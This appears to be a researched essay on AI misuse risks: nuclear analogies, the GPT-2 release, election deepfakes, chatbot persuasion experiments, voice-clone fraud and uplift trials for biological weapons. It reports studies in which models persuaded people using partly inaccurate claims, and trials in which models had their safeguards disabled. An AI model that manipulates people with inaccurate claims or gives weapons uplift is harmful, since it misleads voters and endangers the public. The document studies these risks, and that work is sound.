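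Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, take large industrial plants to make, and can be weighed by inspectors. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and once a company has published them nobody can count the copies. Several of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling advanced chips, since only a few companies make them. Chips are the closest match to uranium, but they give off no radiation for a detector to find, and controlling them does little about a finished model that people can already download.

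The second difference is that a nuclear warhead has only one use, so a treaty can limit warheads without affecting hospitals or power stations. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can also summarise the minutes of a council meeting, and an inspector looking at the software could not tell which job it was for. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in other nuclear technology, because a plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. The IAEA has struggled with that problem for decades, which suggests that separating civilian from military AI may also be difficult.

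Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. The lesson for AI is that rivals will probably refuse rules that preserve one country's lead. The lesson doesn't require AI to resemble uranium, but it assumes that governments still behave as they did in 1946, and one failed plan isn't enough evidence for that.

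Speed is a third difference. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's international security centre, objects to the 2023 statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. It suggests a better comparison is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, crops fail and people starve far from any explosion. The commentary describes a similar chain of effects from disinformation, polarisation and fake media, which spread through society without a single moment of disaster.

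Nuclear winter is a better comparison for some of today's AI harms than a nuclear explosion. But nuclear winter would still begin with a sudden, obvious event, whereas gradual damage from AI might have no clear beginning. Gradual harm also does not rule out sudden harm, since someone who connected an unreliable model to a weapon could cause a disaster in minutes.

A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, described by Associated Press reporters in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND's researchers added that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions, or if a model gains unauthorised access. Jensen and colleagues note that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised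 in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Such promises are hard for outsiders to verify, and they do not cover what the humans will have read before they decide.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. The computer only gave a warning, which Petrov was supposed to report to his superiors, so Ahmed's column is wrong to say that he disobeyed its instructions to retaliate. A language model that summarised such warnings could influence an officer in Petrov's position even if the model had no access to the missiles. Neither Payne's games nor the tests by Jensen and colleagues measured that influence, because neither had a person make the final decision after reading the model's answer.

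## Fraud, propaganda and elections

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but said it would not release the full model because people might use it to deceive the public. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was new at the time. People still cite the decision, either as early responsible behaviour or as the first of many false alarms.

### The text generator that OpenAI held back

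OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses of GPT-2 that the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It admitted that it was unsure of this decision and that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway. GPT-2 was also far from a reliable tool for propaganda. OpenAI usually needed a few attempts to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

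In May, OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages. The gaps between releases gave the company and its outside partners time to look for misuse and study each version's effects. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
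| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (August 2019) said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still stop the full release, but neither did. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because its text scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million version's.

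Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an OpenAI partner, adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. Their test showed that the model could be misused, but not that any extremist group was using it. OpenAI found some people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but reported no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

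OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but warned that it was not accurate enough to use alone. If few posts are machine-written, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that people wrote most of the flagged posts. OpenAI later faced the same problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users were in distress.

Hugh Zhang argued for the full release of OpenAI's language model in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that knowing about a method of deception mostly protects people from it, which is not true of a bomb. In his view, society had survived Photoshop because everybody knew about it, so developers should make the new fakery equally familiar. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people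 had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is stronger for public propaganda than for a private phone call, because someone who knows about voice cloning may still panic on hearing what sounds like their daughter.

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity by withholding GPT-2, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed its caution. The digital rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Several researchers rebuilt GPT-2 fully or partly during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

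The lack of recorded misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The delay was probably not decisive, since other developers had released larger models before November. OpenAI learned more from GPT-3, which it ran on its own servers and could monitor. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people who tried to misuse that model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but also had to deal with role-played racist fantasies and spam for dubious medical products.

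### Did deepfakes swing the elections of 2024?

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was making it worse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later checked that forecast against actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), reviewing every case in a database that Wired magazine had compiled from that year's elections around the world.

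Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of the 22 campaign uses were attempts to improve ordinary publicity. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. They estimated that hiring an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert to make something similar would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each case.

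The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI fakes. A cheap fake is a misleading picture or video made without AI, for example by slowing down a politician's speech so that she seems to slur her words.

The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a recorded phone call in which President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him received a $6 million federal fine, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025. AI saved the consultant some money, but a voice impersonator could have made the same recording.

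Estimating the cost of one fake at a time overlooks scale, because a few hundred dollars is little for one video but a lot for a thousand different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the main expense is getting people to see a fake, and AI doesn't reduce it. That answer is persuasive for ordinary posts but less so for a network of AI-run accounts that can promote one another. The database also contains only cases that journalists found, and at least one of them is a video that used a hired actor instead of AI.

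The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed several elections as they happened. Its May 2024 study found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). Some of the 112 were not due until later in 2024, so the final share could have been higher. The next study covered the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer. One part of it confirmed 16 viral cases, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) reports that the researchers found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate number.

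Samuel Stockwell, who worked on these studies, told a parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation had meaningfully changed any result in 2024. His *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* (2025) gives two reasons. Politicians and influencers produced much more misleading material through ordinary false statements than AI did, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. However, a count of viral cases would miss fakes that spread through private messages.

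Stockwell also describes harm that doesn't depend on the election result. Some voters could no longer tell whether genuine material was real. Sexual deepfakes distressed several female politicians and might discourage other women from standing for office. One British candidate received abuse after people saw his edited profile picture and decided he didn't exist. Stockwell suggests that excessive warnings about AI had helped make that rumour believable.

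### Why mass persuasion is difficult

Before the 2024 elections, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that AI's effects would be small. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already offered more of it than anyone could read, yet most people saw very little, and a small group of committed partisans sought out most of it. AI could improve fake stories, but it could also help journalists improve real ones. Because people see so much more reliable news, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

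*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds evidence from political advertising. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and the adverts only slightly changed who turned out to vote.

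Both papers review other people's research, and the 2023 one says that its evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive news media. That evidence is weaker for countries with few trusted newspapers. A small average effect can also matter in a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A shift of one-tenth of a percentage point in vote share would have been about 6,000 votes.

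No ordinary study could detect a shift that small. If voters are evenly split and researchers compare two groups of n people, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.5 ÷ n).

Researchers would need two million people in each group for a shift of 0.1 percentage points to be twice the standard error. The finding that AI had no measurable effect on an election therefore can't rule out a small effect that decided a close one, but it also gives no reason to believe that one occurred.

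Researchers also lack basic data on what voters saw. For *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025), Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta tried to build a full archive of political AI use but found only 71 examples. Meta and Google labelled some AI-made adverts but left the labels out of the data that researchers could download, so the team had to search adverts one by one for a small grey line of text. They argue that adding one column to the platforms' spreadsheets would help a great deal. They conclude that nobody has enough data to say either that AI is undermining democracy or that the fears are overblown.

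### Ireland in 2025 and the American midterms

A deepfake can affect a vote without changing anyone's political opinions. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake imitating a news report by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the left-wing frontrunner Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and reporters discussing her announcement. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, reports that many thousands of voters saw the video before Meta and YouTube removed copies. Anyone who believed it might have stayed at home.

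Connolly won the presidency with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes despite the video, though it may have kept some of her supporters from voting. In Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared to catch politicians discussing how to rig the vote. In RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), Peter Carlyon notes that the politicians imitated in the recording did not think it had changed the result. One monitoring group had flagged 345,000 other disinformation posts about that election, so it would be hard to isolate the recording's effect.

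Political deepfakes were circulating again well before the American midterms of November 2026. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in April that most state laws only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Such a rule can help voters judge an official campaign advert, but it would have done little against the anonymous Irish video. The number of fakes cannot show whether they changed any result, because researchers would also need to know who saw them and whether those people then voted differently.

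### What happens when the propaganda answers back

Most of the field experiments on persuasion tested adverts and conventional campaign contact. A chatbot can answer a voter's objection immediately, and can do this for thousands of voters at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and compared these participants' results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

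Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views about 41 per cent more than reading a short message it had written. Training models to persuade increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and giving them better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. About 30 per cent of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

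The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This complicates one of Simon and Altay's more reassuring arguments, which cites an experiment where a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a true one. The experiment suggests that models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. Perhaps they are, but people can't check twenty claims in a fast conversation, so a model can also persuade them by sounding well informed.

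Views of candidates may be harder to change than views on individual policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump.

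*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result is stronger evidence than a changed opinion rating because giving money is an action. But it doesn't show that the same conversation would change a vote, and other researchers have not yet repeated the study.

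Paid participants in a persuasion experiment read the messages because that is the job they accepted, while a voter can close the window. Suppose that a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, that 2 per cent of voters agree to talk to it, and that 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day. The average change across the electorate is then

10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points

on an attitude scale, and many people whose attitudes shift slightly will still vote the same way. (These figures are invented.) The other side can run a chatbot too. Simon and Altay cite Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders per person when people had to listen, but that conventional campaigning was still easier to expand.

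The 2 per cent figure is the weak point in this reassurance. People already ask chatbots for advice about work, illness and relationships, so a company that wanted to influence an election would not need to persuade anyone to open its app. In one multi-country survey cited by Simon and Altay in 2025, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news, but the share may have grown since. None of these experiments measured how a trusted assistant that slightly favoured one party would affect its users over a year.

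### Cloned voices and borrowed faces

Fraud requires much less persuasion. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the methods to a US Senate committee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024). Software can clone a voice from about 30 seconds of recorded speech. It represents the voice as a set of numbers, which a speech generator uses to read new words in that voice. Other software can convert an impostor's speech into another person's voice as they talk. A live face-swap tracks the impostor's head and expression and draws another person's face over theirs in each video frame.

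These tools weaken a common check against fraud. Someone who received a strange email from their boss used to be able to ring or ask for a video call, which would usually expose an impostor. In one study that Farid cites, people mistook a cloned voice for the real person 80 per cent of the time. Context can help people spot public fakes, for example when they know that a president would never say such a thing. But fraudsters choose a context that makes the lie more believable by imitating things that really happen, such as a finance director asking for a payment or a frightened child ringing home.

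The largest well-known case came to light in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, apparently from its chief financial officer, but transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the fake footage in advance from existing videos. The case is therefore strong evidence that video impersonation can enable a large theft, but weaker evidence that criminals can keep up the impersonation through a long, unscripted conversation.

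Farid also describes earlier thefts by voice alone, including $243,000 from a British company in 2019 and $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020. In 2023 a mother received a call from what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, followed by a demand for $50,000. She learned that her daughter was safe before paying any money. Without a recording of such a call, nobody can be sure whether the victim heard a cloned voice, a human impersonator or a crying stranger.

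Impersonation fraud was also a large business before AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. About $2.8 billion of that came from business email compromise, in which criminals usually pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI categorized that year's reports by type of fraud, and the categories did not show how much AI contributed.

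Asking victims whether AI was involved only partly solves this problem. Victims often can't tell, and the better the fake, the less likely they are to report it as one. Others may blame AI because falling for a perfect copy is less embarrassing than falling for a bad one. A count based on victims' reports could also include investment scams that only claimed to use AI for trading, and it would miss the many victims who never report a fraud at all. Even a perfect count of losses involving AI would overstate how much AI added to losses, since some of the criminals would have succeeded with an ordinary email.

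### Why fraud is easier to prove

Suppose that a trick works on one person in a thousand. A criminal who tries it on 5,000 people, with each attempt independent of the others, has a chance of finding at least one victim of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

A propagandist with the same success rate who reaches 5,000 voters changes five votes. That will almost certainly not change the election result, whereas the criminal might make a fortune from one success.

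Investigators can also reconstruct a fraud. The bank has a record of the transfer, the company can confirm that its finance officer never ordered it, and the employee can explain why he paid. It is reasonable to conclude that he would not have sent $25 million without the call. Propaganda's effect on an election is harder to trace because the secret ballot hides how each person voted, and voters may not know which of a thousand messages affected them. The evidence would be weak even if propaganda were working, so we should be less confident in saying that it does or doesn't sway elections than in our conclusions about fraud.

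The most worrying election fakes are probably those that most resemble fraud. They make a specific false claim, such as that a candidate has withdrawn or a polling station has closed, and appear too late for many people to check it. Stockwell considers local contests more vulnerable than national ones, because voters may have weaker opinions about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. A few dozen votes can decide a council seat, and a convincing fake recording sent to voters in particular streets on election morning might change that many.

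## Help with biological and chemical weapons

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nobody was known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help as of February 2026. The evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments on uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful or sensitive task with a model than without it.

Whether a model provides uplift is a different question from whether it can state dangerous facts. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts who test chatbots described detailed and alarming answers. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world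 harm. Even if Relman's transcript is as chilling as he says, it would not settle whether the companies are right, because he already had the training to use the answers. A model that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who can find the textbook, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing could help a great deal without revealing any secret.

### How an uplift trial works

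The design comes from medical trials.

1. Researchers recruit people with similar training and assign them to two groups at random, so that the keener or more skilful people don't all end up with the model.
2. Both groups get the same task, time and equipment. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and a model.
3. Assessors score the results without knowing which group each one came from.
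4. The researchers compare the two groups' success rates.

The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, such as a written plan or an experiment with a safe virus. Researchers often switch off the model's safeguards, so the result shows how much extra help the model could give someone who got past its refusals or downloaded a similar model with no working refusals.

### Exercises on paper

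An early warning came from a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without biology training questioned chatbots for an hour. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and gave advice on how to obtain them. Politicians took notice, and that autumn Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, and the students didn't have to make anything, so it couldn't measure how much more a chatbot helps someone build a weapon than a search engine does.

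Two studies in January 2024 added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. RAND asked 12 teams of three people to plan a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and those with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant, and all the plans had serious flaws. The models refused some of the teams' requests, so the study may have understated what they could do.

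OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave a random half of each set access to GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. OpenAI was testing its own product, though it hired an outside biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, to help.

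A US commission on biotechnology concluded the same year that language models did not meaningfully add to the risk from existing sources of information, according to CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. That was a reasonable interpretation of tests on 2023 models.

### Question tests and the precautions of 2025

By 2025 the models were outscoring specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the non-profit SecureBio about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own.

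In a study by Scale AI, an American company, novices who could consult language models scored 28 per cent on the test. Across eight biology tests, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The best models score about twice as high on their own as the novices did with help. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but beginners can also ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer.

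High scores like these made it harder for companies to argue that a model was safe because it lacked expert-level knowledge. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and tighter security around its weights. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its published report on the model's tests, the company could not rule out serious uplift. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent. Failing to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it, so these safeguards don't prove that either model could help a beginner make a weapon.

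Anthropic's evidence included an uplift trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that had no safeguards. An outside consultancy, Deloitte, graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study used a much older model.

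### Beginners in a real laboratory

Written plans can't show whether someone has the practical skill to carry them out. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site put 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

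An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using a language model before being assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The organisers set goals without explaining how to reach them, and participants had to pick out the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

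The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a safe imitation of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic code. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples, so the assessors could not tell who had used a model. The team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

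| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 68.8% (53 of 77) |

Five people finished the core sequence without a model and four finished it with one. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people less likely to finish, and with so few finishers it isn't strong evidence that the models made no difference either. The team calculated that a trial with these success rates would have only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

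The models may have helped with smaller steps. The model group did better at growing cells, but if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still appear about 6 per cent of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

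Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The model users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board: Sentinel Bio, a charity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The researchers consulted them on the design but kept control of it. Industry funding is a reason to scrutinize a reassuring result, but the blind scoring and advance registration would have made this one hard to skew.

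### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

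Suppose that 20 per cent of beginners succeed at some task using the internet (an invented figure). The trial's best estimate is that about 28 per cent would succeed if they also had a language model, with an interval of 15 to 52 per cent. A fivefold improvement is therefore very unlikely for these tasks, these models and similar people, but the trial does not rule out a doubling, no effect or a slight hindrance. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

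Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair summary. Saying that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, or that it gives them a 40 per cent boost, would overstate the findings.

A small advantage at each step could also add up. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a plan with seven steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. She concludes that AI can make some steps easier and still leave an unskilled attacker almost certain to fail. If a model made one of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would rise only from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. But if it multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, the result would be

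(0.5 × 1.42)⁷ ≈ 9 per cent.

So her conclusion depends on AI helping with only a few steps, and she argues that the rest are physical. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which exaggerates the contrast, since a person who is good at one laboratory task is likely to be good at the next. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for the core sequence, no larger than for a typical task.

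### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics think information was never the main obstacle. Lentzos and colleagues argue that living organisms change and respond to handling in ways that are hard to predict, so a weapon-maker needs hands-on skill developed through a long period of trial and error. They consider this skill a bigger barrier than getting the materials. Scientists call it tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. The trial left out other obstacles, since Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and supplies, and nobody had to grow a dangerous organism in quantity, keep it stable or spread it.

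The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo partly supports the sceptics. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 infected nobody. But its chemists did make the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The case is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and nobody has published a chemical equivalent of the Active Site trial.

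CeSIA reports that in 2022 researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to look for poisons, and it produced designs for 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. This experiment is often quoted without its limits. The system was a specialised design tool, not a chatbot, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals and test whether the predictions were right.

David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise.

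### The case for worrying anyway

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite lesson from that mismatch. He worries that AI will give expertise to people who already have the motive. By the earlier arithmetic for a mass-casualty attack, even a small uplift would be worth preventing, but that arithmetic doesn't show whether AI provides any.

The trial's results also became dated quickly. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors notes that companies launched four new leading models while it was running. He wants new trials about twice a year, and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, less than the cost of one well-known set of biology test questions. Adding another model costs little once the participants are there. Even so, nobody had published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models by October.

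SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. According to the one-line summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the beginners back. This makes the result considerably less reassuring, because a better model may well stop recommending the wrong materials, even if it can't improve anyone's manual skill. The participants also had only about 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could take much longer.

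Help for trained people could matter more than help for beginners. A biologist already knows how to handle cells, and can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, although this could be due to chance. In later work with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 repeatedly revise a harmless laboratory procedure, and the model found a new way to make it more efficient. This is useful evidence that a model can help professionals, but the work had no comparison group of professionals working without one. The METR post calls for trials with expert teams but says they will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and original research is difficult to score.

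Some of the users who cause concern already have laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis. Research on dangerous pathogens can look much the same whether it is for a vaccine or a weapon, so the requests don't show what the scientists intended. The public also has only Anthropic's account of them. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist quoted in the same analysis, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk. He is more concerned about specialised models trained directly on genetic data.

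The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides a rough link between laboratory results and real-world risk. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently saw obstacles other than beginners' lack of laboratory skill. The forecasters had also expected far more participants to finish the trial than actually did, which is a reason not to give their estimate much weight.

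### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic sorts its models using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

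Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places the underlying model at CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion. The company says Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic had given Opus 5 the same rating in July.

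CB-1 does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, in which beginners with models did no better at the core sequence. The trial tested models that were more than a year older, and Anthropic bases its judgement on a range of tests, many of which involve no laboratory work. Calling a model CB-1 is a decision to protect against that kind of help, and does not mean that somebody with a basic technical background has made a weapon.

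Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold during the year. In June it wrote that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. At the time, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such actors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic then reworded it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its safety policy.

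The new wording may be easier to apply, since almost any good research assistant helps significantly. It also sets a higher bar, so "not CB-2" in a July card and a September card doesn't necessarily mean that the two models passed the same test.

Anthropic has run comparisons with 2026 models, but these tested written plans rather than laboratory work. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, 33 biologists with doctorates took part. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 studies, though even the best plans were not fully workable. This is the clearest sign so far that models help trained people with planning, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and the trial doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

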